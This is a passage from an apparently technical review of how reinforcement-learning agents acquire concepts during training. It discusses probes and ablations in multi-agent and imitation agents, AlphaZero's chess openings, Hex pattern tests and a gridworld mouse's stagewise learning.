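Bhoopchand and colleagues trained the imitation agents to represent the expert rather than leaving them to learn this on their own. They added an "attention loss", a second training objective in which the network had to predict the expert's position relative to the agent. This pushed the network to represent the expert from the first updates, before the agent could follow it.

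Agents trained without this loss ignored the expert and scored zero on average over ten seeds. This suggests that the representation had to form before the agents could learn to imitate, as the specialised attention heads formed first in BERT. The evidence is not conclusive, because an extra prediction task can help a network in other ways. Training the network to predict something irrelevant, such as the position of an obstacle, would be a useful control.

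The researchers found individual neurons with clear roles in the trained networks. One type, which they call a "social neuron", responds differently depending on whether the expert is present. They used a linear probe to locate such neurons in three kinds of trained agent, and the difference between agents with and without the attention loss suggests that the loss was at least partly responsible for these neurons. They also altered activations to test the neurons' importance, but they reported the effect on the probe's accuracy. This shows how much the probe relied on the neurons, but not whether the agent needed them to follow the expert.

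A "goal neuron" fires while the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the sphere is the correct one. The researchers found it by looking for activations that varied strongly over a game. Like the social neuron, it comes from fully trained agents and cannot be placed in one of the four stages.

Neither neuron is enough for the task, because following requires the expert's position and remembering requires the order of the spheres. The agents' behaviour is better evidence that the network stored the order of the spheres. In 1,000 trials of the fully trained agent, every complete cycle went in the direction the expert had shown, although the reverse would have earned just as much. The agent also kept repeating a wrong route after the expert that had shown it was gone. Nothing in view then indicated the route, so it must have been in the network's memory.

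The network must therefore have stored the route by the third stage, since an agent cannot act on a route it has not stored. It might already have done so in the second stage, when the agent could follow the expert and did not need to remember the route. Probing checkpoints from both stages for the expert's direction of travel would show when the network stored it.

### Testing whether agents use what they represent

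Information about a partner can be readable from an agent's network yet have little effect on how the agent plays. Cao (2026), in *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, trained two agents to reach separate goals through three corridors without colliding. The agents were model-free, meaning that they learned without a model that predicts how the world will change, and neither could see the other's assigned goal. At the start of a game, a linear probe on one agent's network predicted its partner's choice of corridor no better than chance, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy across the three answers) of 0.344. By the fifth step, the score was 0.903.

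The agents were already fully trained, so this rise took place within a game rather than over training. By the fifth step the partner has also walked part of the way, so the natural baseline would be a probe on its position alone. When Cao added the probe's direction for a corridor to the agent's activations, the probability of the next action changed slightly, but the agent's overall path did not. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random direction. Cao thinks the policy may use directions other than the one the probe found to get the partner's goal. Cao also warns that the two agents shared parameters, as in hide-and-seek, so the probe's success may not come from the agent watching its partner.

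*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) uses a "concept bottleneck policy", a network that must output estimates of chosen facts, such as a teammate's position and orientation, and base its actions on them. Researchers therefore don't have to search the network for the direction that represents each fact. They can overwrite one estimate and measure how much reward the team loses. This test distinguished teams that coordinated from teams whose members acted independently. In the coordinating team, both agents relied heavily on their estimates of which way the teammate was facing.

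Most of these tests compare trained teams, but one helps explain a swing in reward in capture the flag, where the red team found a dominant strategy at episode 55. One red agent did worse only when Grupen altered its estimates of the attacking blue agent and of its own flag, which identified it as a defender. The other red agent, the attacker, depended on its estimates of both opponents and both flags. The design forces every policy to represent its teammates, so it cannot show that such representations arise unprompted. It is better suited to showing when a policy starts to rely on them, if researchers repeat the intervention at successive checkpoints.

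The clearest causal tests in ordinary networks come from a group that compares artificial agents with mice. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) trained an explorer and a chaser with separate networks. Both earned reward for visiting new tiles, and the chaser also earned reward for colliding with the explorer. Over 20,000 training iterations, the chaser collided with the explorer more often and kept it in view for longer. The explorer's behaviour also came to account for more of the variation in the part of the chaser's network activity that determines its actions. This share fell in chasers trained without the collision reward or without sight of the explorer.

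Chasers with a stronger representation of the explorer also scored more collisions. But good chasing may partly explain the stronger representation, because a chaser that keeps the explorer in view receives more information about it. The results do not establish whether the strength of the representation or the number of collisions rose first.

To test for a causal role, Zhang and colleagues looked for activity that the two trained networks had in common. If the rows of X and Y hold the activations of the chaser and the explorer at the same moments, with their averages subtracted, the decomposition

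XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

gives pairs of directions, one in each network, ordered by how strongly activity along them varies together. The researchers took the chaser's top ten directions, U₁₀, and replaced its activations h with h − U₁₀U₁₀ᵀh before the network chose an action. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of randomly chosen variation had no significant effect.

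The trained chaser therefore uses this part of its activity, but this doesn't show that the similarity between the networks itself matters. The shared directions contain information about the explorer, and without that information the chaser will chase badly whether or not its activity matches the explorer's.

*Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing individual and coordinated play. Two agents with separate networks first spent 4,000 iterations individually learning to visit a target and then collect a reward. For the next 4,000 iterations, they earned the reward only if they reached their targets within two steps of each other. They could see each other in both phases. Hiding the partner did not hurt performance after the first phase but sharply reduced successful trials after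 the second.

After the second phase, the partner alone accounted for more of the variation in the networks' activity, and the agent itself accounted for less. The value function had not previously responded when the partner visited its target, but now it rose if the agent was also close to its own target. New units had also appeared for two decisions, to "proceed" when both agents were near their targets and to "hold" when the partner was still far away.

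Jiang and colleagues then switched these units off in the trained agents. Without the proceed units, the agents made 73% fewer visits to their targets, but this could mean only that they had lost the ability to act. Removing the hold units was more informative, because the agents still visited their targets about as often as before but mistimed more of the visits and succeeded in fewer trials. Removing random units had little effect, even when these accounted for as much of the network's variation. The agents therefore needed the hold units in particular to wait for their partners.

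The agents could see their partner throughout the first phase, but they began to rely on that information only after the researchers changed the reward. The internal comparison is between the two phases as a whole, so it does not show whether the hold units formed before the agents began to wait for each other or while they were learning to do so.

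## Chess: the burst of opening knowledge in AlphaZero

In the football and imitation experiments, most of the internal measurements come from fully trained agents or compare long phases of training. There is a much fuller record of training for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) probed the network throughout training and tracked which opening moves it preferred. AlphaZero adopted the standard openings within the first few per cent of training, at about the time that many human chess concepts could first be read from the network.

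### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's method. The network takes a position s and produces a probability pₐ for each move a and a value v that estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).

AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a series of simulated continuations from the current position. At each point in a continuation, the search favours moves that it has tried less often, that the network considers likely, and that led to high values in earlier continuations. How often the search tried each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, and AlphaZero draws its move from these. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z. Training then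 adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

The first term makes the value match the result, the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. For example, if the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but its continuations turn out well and the search spends 40% of its visits on it, training raises the move's probability towards 40%. Later searches then start from the higher probability.

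This loop can reinforce itself only if the values differ between moves. If the network gives all the resulting positions about the same value, the visits roughly follow the move probabilities it already had, so training changes those probabilities little.

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps, with 4,096 positions per step. They replaced the copy of the network that played the games only every 1,000 steps, so the network often learned from games by an older version of itself. The step at which a skill appears therefore depends partly on this schedule. By step 25,000, AlphaZero had completed only 25 rounds of self-play, each with an updated copy. If progress depends mainly on the number of rounds, replacing the copy every 2,000 steps would delay a skill that appears at step 25,000 to about step 50,000. If it depends mainly on the number of parameter updates, the skill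 would still appear near step 25,000. McGrath and colleagues report no run with a different schedule, so the steps at which skills appear in their run should not be compared directly with those for other systems.

### A grid of probes

The network has 20 blocks of layers. Each block adds its output to the activations it receives, so information passes on to the next block unless something overwrites it. For each block d, each checkpoint and each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained a separate linear probe g. If z₀ is the input position, z_d the activations after block d, and c(z₀) the correct value of the concept, the probe's weights are

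w* = argmin { mean[(g_w(z_d) − c(z₀))²] + λ‖w‖₁ }.

The last term penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero, so the probe relies on relatively few activations. The researchers chose the penalty's strength, λ, by testing on separate positions.

Some of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for things like material (the total value of a side's pieces), king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote the other 116 themselves, including whether the side to move can capture the opponent's queen. For yes/no concepts, they rescaled the probe's accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. For numerical concepts, they used r², the share of the variation that the probe explains.

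The scores for each concept form a grid of training steps by blocks, which shows when the concept became decodable and in which blocks. Block 0 is the raw input and step 0 is the untrained network, so both serve as baselines. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere.

A comparison over training requires the same positions at every checkpoint, and these all came from 100,000 recorded human games. Such games contain sensible openings, which AlphaZero rarely played early in training, so early checkpoints were tested on positions unlike those they had learned from. This may have lowered their scores.

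A second analysis measured how closely AlphaZero's own judgement followed the concepts. McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's value from a list of concept scores c with

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b),

where tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. A large weight on material means that the network tends to give a higher value to the side with more material. This comes closer than a probe to measuring what the network uses, though it is still a correlation.

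### Opening moves over a million steps

White's classic first moves are 1. e4, which moves the king's pawn two squares, and 1. d4, which moves the queen's pawn two squares. An untrained AlphaZero gives all 20 possible first moves about the same probability.

| Training steps | Concepts in the network | Opening moves and play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No concept significantly predicts the value | All first moves about equally likely |
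| 2,000 | Material and space begin to predict the value | Still about equal |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict it slightly | Still about equal |
| 10,000–30,000 | Most of the importance of material learned | Exchanges of pieces judged much better |
| 25,000–60,000 | Many concepts become decodable from about 32,000 | Standard openings adopted |
| About 100,000 | Material becomes harder to decode from later blocks | One run adopts the Berlin defence |
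| 128,000 | Relative values of the pieces close to those in chess books | Better judgement of which attacks will succeed |

The change in opening play was abrupt. The probabilities of White's first moves stayed roughly uniform for 25,000 steps, and then 1. e4 became established within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. For 1. e4 and 1. d4 together, the change took about 30,000 steps. After 1. e4, the replies 1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6 initially had a combined probability of 20%, as expected if all 20 legal replies were equally likely. Their combined probability rose to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

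Some moves gained popularity only briefly in this period. After 1. e4 e5, AlphaZero quickly took up both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3, then dropped 2. d4 almost as quickly.

A small advantage per round of self-play is enough to produce the shift in replies. For the four replies to go from 20% to 80%, their odds have to rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. Over the 35 rounds in this window, that is about 8% per round. But if the odds had grown at this rate from the beginning, the four replies would have reached 64% by step 25,000. Compounding can explain why the change was fast, but not why it started so late. Something else must have kept the search from favouring these moves for the first 25 rounds. Most likely, the network's values did not yet distinguish good openings from bad ones.

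McGrath and colleagues took these probabilities from the network without search, so the probabilities measure what the network had learned about which moves to play. The moves AlphaZero played with search could have improved slightly earlier.

### What Kramnik saw in the games

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and a co-author of the paper, compared four versions of AlphaZero from a single run before seeing its other results. Each version played 100 games against the next.

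The 32,000-step version won all its games against the 16,000-step version. Kramnik thought the earlier version had only a crude understanding of material and lost pieces through bad exchanges, whereas the later one had a solid grasp of what pieces were worth. The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step version with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss. Kramnik attributed this mainly to king safety, because the weaker version underestimated attacks against its king and overestimated its own attacks. The 128,000-step version was better still at judging which attacks would work. The paper reports that it won 52 games, drew 20 and lost 8, although these add up to only 80.

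Kramnik's assessment is consistent with the value regression, in which material becomes important before king safety does. It also covers a change in play that is not visible in the opening moves, because a network can become much better at exchanging pieces while its first moves are still close to random.

### Did knowledge of material prepare the openings?

McGrath and colleagues propose that AlphaZero first learns what the pieces are worth, then that mobility is useful, and then which openings are good. They present the link to openings as a hypothesis, which is plausible because no piece can be captured on the first move, so AlphaZero cannot distinguish 1. e4 from a pointless pawn move by counting material. It needs some way to value the freer position that 1. e4 gives White, and that freedom affects the result only if the players can convert it into a concrete gain.

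The first part of this order is well supported. Material began to predict the network's value estimate by step 2,000, more than 20,000 steps before the opening moves changed, so AlphaZero did not need standard openings to start learning about material.

The order of the later changes is much less clear. McGrath and colleagues date most of the learning about material to steps 10,000 to 30,000, which overlaps with the start of the opening change at 25,000. They say that mobility entered the network's evaluation over the same period, but that its weight increased substantially only from 32,000. But ChessBase's *Winning starts with what you know*, an account for chess players, puts the rapid jump in the importance of material at around 32,000 steps and says that opening theory begins to develop at the same point.

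The spacing of the checkpoints may explain part of the confusion. McGrath and colleagues mention steps 2,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 for the concepts and for Kramnik's matches, which suggests that they mostly doubled the interval each time. If they did the same for the probes, a concept that was hard to decode at 16,000 and easy at 32,000 could have become decodable at any point in between. It could therefore have appeared up to 9,000 steps before the opening change at step 25,000 or up to 7,000 steps after it. Probes on checkpoints 1,000 steps apart between 16,000 and 40,000 would narrow this down. Closer spacing would add little, because the self-play network changed only every 1,000 steps.

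Even if one change clearly came first, that would not prove it caused the other. Better openings may have improved the probe scores by leading to positions more like those in the human games on which the probes were tested. Probing the same checkpoints on a fixed set of positions from AlphaZero's own early games would test this.

AlphaZero may also have learned openings directly from experience, without using general concepts such as mobility. Every game starts from the same position, so opening positions come up far more often than any others. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) studied AlphaZero agents of different sizes in four other board games. In Connect Four, the agents' value estimates were most accurate for the most frequent positions, even though a conventional solver took far longer to solve these than rarer ones, so frequency can affect accuracy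 more than difficulty does. However, the paper compared networks of different sizes, not stages of training. The opening position was also just as frequent at step 5,000 as at step 30,000, so frequency alone does not explain the delay.

A combined explanation is possible. While AlphaZero still gives away pieces, the result of a game depends mostly on those mistakes and hardly on the first move. As it stops, the opening affects the result more, and the network can quickly learn the values of the most frequent positions. Material knowledge would then be necessary for the opening burst, but only because it made the results more informative. The network would not have to use its representation of material when choosing an opening.

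Two experiments could help separate these explanations. Researchers could suppress the representation of material during training, as Chen and colleagues did with specialised attention heads in BERT, and see whether the network learned openings later. They could also train a new network on self-play games from a version that already handled material well. If the new network learned openings before it represented material, it would have needed the better games rather than the concept of material. McGrath and colleagues ran no such experiments, and they note that their method measures correlation, not causation.

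### Four runs, two openings

The Ruy Lopez is an opening that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, after which Black has two main replies. One is 3...Nf6, known as the Berlin defence, and the other is the pawn move 3...a6. Many experts now consider them equally good. McGrath and colleagues checked which one AlphaZero preferred after a million steps in four runs with different seeds:

| Run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
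|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Each of the four runs strongly preferred one move, with two choosing the Berlin and two choosing 3...a6. Because of this split, the averages over the runs are close, at 49% for the Berlin and 45% for 3...a6. In one run that chose the Berlin, the preference formed quickly after about 100,000 steps, long after many of the concepts had become decodable.

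The original AlphaZero, which trained for 700,000 steps, also favoured the Berlin. According to chess24, a chess news site, the position after 3...Nf6 was the most common of its kind in the program's self-play games after four hours of training and again at the end, after nine hours. Four hours corresponds to about 300,000 steps, so the program probably favoured the Berlin for more than half of its training.

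The training loop probably explains why the runs separated. If two moves are about equally good, a small chance difference in their estimated values makes the search explore one of them more. Training then raises that move's probability, so AlphaZero plays it more often and learns to handle the resulting positions. AlphaZero gets less practice with the other move and may come to underrate it. Two runs with the same general understanding of chess can therefore end up with different openings.

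This limits what the probes can reveal about the next strategy. The value regression combined three seeds, and across them material came before mobility and king safety. Such general concepts may show that a network is ready to choose an opening, but they give no reason to expect the Berlin in one run and 3...a6 in another. A more specific measurement might help predict the choice, such as a comparison of the values a network gives to the positions after the two moves, at checkpoints shortly before its preference forms.

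All the AlphaZero runs moved away from choosing the first move uniformly, but after a million training steps the move probabilities still had an average entropy of 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Human first moves instead became more varied over time. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, their entropy was only 0.33 bits, because almost everyone played 1. e4, and by the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the difference may come partly from the records, since AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner, while the human records are mostly of relatively strong players.

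### Concepts that become harder to decode

For many concepts, the probe scores rose over about the first ten blocks and then stayed level. But some concepts became harder to decode as AlphaZero got stronger. After about 100,000 steps, probes on the later blocks predicted one of Stockfish's material scores less accurately than before. Scores for Stockfish's measure of threats also rose and then fell. "Imbalance", which concerns the combination of pieces each side has, was decodable from early blocks but not from the last one.

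One reading is that early blocks compute the material balance, intermediate blocks use it, and later blocks stop representing these concepts because their capacity goes to choosing a move. The information would not disappear by itself, so the later blocks would have to cancel it or obscure it with other signals. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of another fully trained chess network, gives this reading some support. It found that playing strength rose sharply in the late layers, where look-ahead mechanisms also appeared.

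The other reading is that AlphaZero develops a better version of the concept, which no longer matches Stockfish's formula. McGrath and colleagues found an example when they examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of these positions, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12, Black's queen could be captured in an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because a separate part of the program follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to account for the remaining moves. The probe's error therefore probably came from information in the network that the formula leaves out.

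The two readings predict different results for a probe that counts pieces. If the network represents material in a more refined way, the probe should still be able to decode how many rooks each side has, even from the later blocks. If the later blocks discard material altogether, the count should also become harder to decode. In either case, a falling score does not show that AlphaZero lost its knowledge of piece values, because its play continued to improve.

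The choice of concepts also limits what the probes can find. McGrath and colleagues used a second method that doesn't need a list of concepts. It splits the activations into recurring patterns, but most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search for concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack.

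### Other chess networks during training

McGrath and colleagues did not release AlphaZero's code or network weights, and repeating its training is expensive. For *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), Hammersborg and Strümke therefore trained similar agents on smaller boards. They took test positions from games between all the checkpoints because no large collections of human games exist for these versions of chess.

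On a four-by-five board, the agent first developed a representation of which side had more material. After about 30 rounds of self-play, a probe could also detect whether the agent was threatening the opponent's queen, and after about 50, whether checkmate was available. AlphaZero followed the same broad order, with material before threats. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that material comes first because it is a simple way to predict the winner when both sides play almost at random.

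Their results also show why the untrained baseline matters. On a six-by-six board, with a larger network in which information could bypass layers, probes could already decode material and checkmate threats at the start of training. The smaller agent represented being in check only weakly throughout training, even though it learned to play well enough that almost all its games ended in draws, the correct result for its board.

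*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) follows a network as it learns which moves are legal. It first learned to move only its own pieces, then to find a single legal move, and then to recognise all of them, each time on familiar kinds of position before unfamiliar ones. Most of the improvement came early, and the rest came slowly. *ChessArena* (2025) studies a language model trained on chess with reinforcement learning. The researchers compared its written reasoning on the same positions at different points in training and found that a marked preference for winning material appeared only late. The model could already analyse positions reasonably well at the start, so this is more a change in priorities than the discovery of a concept.

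Neither study measured concepts inside the network alongside a change in strategy. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) looks inside a chess network, but that network's parameters no longer change.

Training runs on a smaller scale can now be detailed enough to date a transition like AlphaZero's. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a run of 408,500 steps, divided into blocks of 500. The run used 837 million training positions, counting repeats, more than three times as many as AlphaZero had used by step 60,000. The paper tracks prediction errors, the size of the parameter updates and playing strength. Running concept probes and recording opening probabilities at each block would also show whether the concepts or the opening preferences changed first, if the smaller system goes through a similar burst.

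## Hex: whether AlphaZero encodes a concept before it uses it

McGrath and colleagues could not settle whether AlphaZero's chess concepts or its opening preferences changed first, partly because no single concept corresponds to an opening. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, made a closer comparison in the board game Hex. For each of nine concepts, they measured whether a probe could decode the concept from AlphaZero's network and tested whether the agent could use it in play. For most of the concepts, the agent began to pass these tests before the probes improved.

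### The game and the bridge

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to build a chain from the top edge to the bottom, and White from the left edge to the right. Stones never move, a draw is impossible, and Black, who moves first, wins with perfect play.

A bridge is two stones of the same colour that do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner can connect the stones by filling the other.

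On a 9×9 board with columns a to i from the left and rows 1 to 9 from the top, each row sits half a cell further right than the one above, so e5 touches e4, f4, d5, f5, d6 and e6. Suppose Black has stones on e1 to e4 and d6 to d9, and White has stones on a5 to c5 and f5 to i5. Black's stones on e4 and d6 form a bridge, because both touch the two empty cells d5 and e5. If White plays d5, Black plays e5 and wins. Any other reply loses, because White then takes e5 and completes row 5. White's move to d5 leaves 65 empty cells, so a random reply would be right 1.5% of the time.

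### A probe and a test for each concept

Jones (2021) trained the agents for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. For their main results, Lovering and colleagues used the strongest one. Its network has eight layers of 512 units each, and its search is limited to 64 nodes per move. As Black, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a strong conventional Hex program. The team examined 21 checkpoints from its training run, although their supplement lists only 20.

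Four of the nine concepts (the bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span) are patterns in the interior of the board that guarantee a connection. A fifth, the edge pattern, guarantees a connection from a single stone to one side of the board. Two more concern ladders, in which one player keeps advancing and the other has to block each advance. In a bottleneck, the defender succeeds in blocking, while in an escape, the attacker already has a stone further along that lets them break through. The last two are dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them, and captured cells, which one player can make dead if the other plays there.

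For each probe, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern. They placed the pattern at various points on an empty board and added random opposing stones. The boards without the pattern had the same stones, but the pattern's stones were scattered. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board using the same random rearrangement. The shuffled boards contained the same information, but their patterns had no meaning in Hex, so the difference in probe accuracy between real and shuffled boards gives each concept's selectivity.

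The behavioural tests use 100 positions per concept. In the tests for the seven connection and ladder concepts, as in the example above, the agent wins if it uses the pattern correctly and loses if it does not. For dead and captured cells, the agent plays both sides of the game to the end and passes the test if it never fills the cell.

Lovering and colleagues threatened the agent with an immediate loss in their tests because AlphaZero gets the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one. They let the agent continue 100 times from one position where a win for Black was already assured, and in 49 of these games it took more moves than necessary. Pass rates fell when they removed the threat from the tests. An agent can therefore ignore a winning connection just because it has other ways to win.

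### The order of events

The agent with search began to improve on the tests about halfway through training. The policy network, which picks a move without search, improved later. By the end, the agent could use all seven connection and ladder concepts to win.

Before the pass rates rose, the search scored the correct move more than one standard deviation above the average move in a growing share of positions. Lovering and colleagues interpret this increase as "pre-conceptual" information, which for the bridge became a usable concept about 60% of the way through training.

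The early rise may have a simpler explanation. If the scores of 65 possible moves followed a bell curve, about ten of them would be more than one standard deviation above average. A move therefore needs to be only roughly in the top ten to count on this measure, whereas to pass the test it has to be the one the agent plays. Steady improvement would reach the easier standard first. The scores also came from the search, so they do not show that the information was already in the network. (A later section discusses whether such partial signs can serve as forecasts.)

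To compare tests and probes, the researchers dated the start of learning to the first checkpoint at which a score was 5% above its baseline:

| Concepts | Which improved first | By the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | Tests, most clearly of all the groups | Agent uses them, probes decode them well |
| Edge pattern | Tests | Agent uses it, probe decodes it well |
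| Ladder bottleneck and escape | Exceptions, because probes detect them easily | Agent uses them, but selectivity is low |
| Dead and captured cells | Tests | Agent still fails about 25% of tests, and probes do less well |

The ladder concepts are poor evidence that the network learned a concept before the agent used it. Ladders occur along the edges of the board and can take fewer forms than the other concepts, so a probe can recognise them with little help from what the network has learned.

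Test performance started to improve before probe accuracy, but both levelled off near the end of training. The supplement compares the same events in three other agents, with networks of two, four and eight layers. It also shows that the agents' Elo ratings rose at about the same time as probe accuracy, so measuring only playing strength would not have revealed that probe accuracy lagged behind test performance.

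The percentages seem to be shares of the number of checkpoints, not of the amount of training. Jones spaced the checkpoints exponentially, so the total computation grew by a fixed multiple from each one to the next. If that multiple were 1.5, for example, the tenth of 20 checkpoints ("halfway") would come after only 1.7% of the total computation and the twelfth ("60%") after 3.9%. This spacing makes early changes look more gradual than they were and prevents a direct comparison with the widths and lead times in other experiments, but it does not affect the order of events.

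### The network had not learned the board first

The network's first layer receives the board as a plain list of cells that doesn't show which ones are neighbours, so one might expect the network to learn which cells touch before it learns patterns such as the bridge.

The first layer gives each cell its own list of weights. Lovering and colleagues took the dot product of each pair of lists, which is large when the lists are similar, and checked whether the cells with the most similar lists were neighbours on the board. The match between similar weights and neighbouring cells first improved about halfway through training, after the agent had begun to do better on the behavioural tests. By the fifteenth of 20 checkpoints, it was nearly perfect.

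This makes it unlikely that the early rise in the correct move's score came from a general map of the board. The network may still have represented some of the board's geometry in later layers, which this measurement did not cover. But the researchers found no sign of a fixed order in which the network learned the board first and the patterns afterwards.

They also found that the layer in which a concept was easiest to decode depended on how soon it mattered. The probes did best in the last layers if a pattern was already connected to the edges, so that using it would win immediately, and in the middle layers if it was useful only in the longer term. Lovering and colleagues suggest that an immediate win may require more information from across the board or bear more directly on the choice of move.

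### Why the search is ahead of the network

The lag follows from AlphaZero's training, in which the network learns to imitate the search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that search finds strong moves from a single position but learns nothing that carries over to others. In the example, search can find e5 without recognising a bridge, by trying the move and reaching a win for Black. In the next position, it has to start again.

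The network has to learn something more general, because a 9×9 board has room for 176 different bridges of each colour and nothing in the network's design indicates that they are the same pattern. Training on the moves the search found in many positions gradually gives the network a shortcut that works for all of them. So the concept can become decodable well after the search first used it.

But the search also depends on the network. With only 64 nodes and 65 empty cells, the search cannot examine every move and reply, so the network's move probabilities and value estimates have to direct it to the right ones. This may be why the agent did not pass the tests from the start. Lovering and colleagues note that the network could instead have learned a concept through its value estimates before the search used it.

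Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, had already measured how search and network improve each other on a 9×9 Hex board. They trained a network to imitate a search with 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, so it was roughly as strong. A search guided by this network won 97% of its games against the original search. A search with twice as many simulations but no network won only 56%.

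As this process continued, later networks playing without search easily beat earlier versions of the search. A network therefore lags behind the search of the same period. It may have learned everything an older search could do while the current search, which uses that network, is already finding something new.

### How much of the lag could come from the measurements

Several features of the comparison make the probes look late, including the rule for dating the start of learning. Suppose a test score rises from 2% to 100% while a probe's accuracy rises from 65% to 95%, both in a straight line over the same ten checkpoints. If "5% above baseline" means five percentage points, the test reaches that level after half a checkpoint and the probe after 1.7, although both started rising together. Dating each from when it had completed the same share of its total rise would remove this difference.

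For the four interior patterns, the researchers probed versions connected to the edges and versions that were not, and the dates in their comparison combine both. The behavioural tests use only connected patterns. If the network learned the unconnected patterns later, including them would make the average probe date later. The lag was clearest for these same four concepts, so dates for the connected versions alone would be useful.

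The probes and the tests may also put the network at a disadvantage, because both use artificial boards that might never occur in self-play. The search can work out the consequences of a move from the rules even on an unfamiliar board, but the network may represent a bridge in familiar positions and not in these.

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge another problem with the tests. All the forced positions require the agent to stop an opponent who is about to complete a chain. An agent could have learned this general skill first and the individual patterns later, in which case the tests and the probes would measure different things. However, pass rates differed between concepts, which suggests that the particular pattern mattered somewhat.

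The comparison also rests on little data. About 20 checkpoints are too few to separate events that happened close together, and each of the four agents comes from a single training run. The study's three seeds repeat the probes and tests, not the training. The bare policy network also passed the tests later than the search did, which is better evidence of a lag because both were given the same tests and a pass meant the same thing for both.

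None of this establishes whether the network itself encodes a concept before it can act on it. That would require comparing the probe results with the bare policy network's performance at each checkpoint. Lovering and colleagues also did not intervene on the representations. They could have removed the direction for the bridge at successive checkpoints to see when its removal began to make the policy network fail the bridge tests but not the others.

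### What a probe of the network would miss

Because of the lag, a forecast of the whole agent's behavior based only on its network could come too late. A researcher who waited until a probe could decode the bridge might conclude that the agent was about to learn to use bridges, when it was already using search to win with them.

The size of the search also matters. Jones found that an agent can make up for less training with more search, so the same checkpoint may pass more tests if it gets more than 64 nodes. The network's activations for a given position and the results of any probe would stay the same. Researchers therefore need to run the behavioural tests with the amount of search the agent will actually have.

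The same lag may have occurred in chess, where the opening preferences came from the network without search. It cannot occur in hide-and-seek or Capture the Flag, because those agents choose their actions without tree search.

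## A gridworld agent: measuring the complexity of the solution at each transition

Each probe in the chess and Hex studies tested for one concept that the researchers had chosen beforehand. Another approach measures how complex the network's solution is as a whole, so it needs no list of concepts. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, applies this approach to an agent in a small grid. The agent learns alone, so the study is only a comparison case, but the researchers could calculate exactly how good its policy was at every checkpoint.

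### A mouse that learns to find cheese

The agent is a mouse on an 11×11 grid with one piece of cheese. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. If it reaches the cheese at step T, it earns a reward of γ^(T−1), where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.98, a ten-step route earns 0.83 and a fourteen-step route earns 0.77. In the main set of runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of games and in a random cell in the rest.

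A policy's regret is the best possible average reward minus the policy's own average reward. There are only 72,600 combinations of position and previous move, so the researchers could compute regret exactly instead of estimating it from sample games.

Most runs with these settings went through three stages:

- In the wandering stage, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
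- In the corner stage, it takes a shortest route to the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if it can do so on the way.
- In the cheese stage, it goes straight to the cheese.

A mouse in the corner stage finds the cheese in about 57% of all games. It succeeds in every corner game and in 29% of the others, where the cheese happens to lie above the mouse, to its left, or both.

The mixture of games produces these stages. If the cheese is only ever in the corner, the mouse learns to go there and keeps doing so even when the cheese is elsewhere. The mouse does not learn to prefer the corner if the cheese is always in a random cell, so it skips both early stages.

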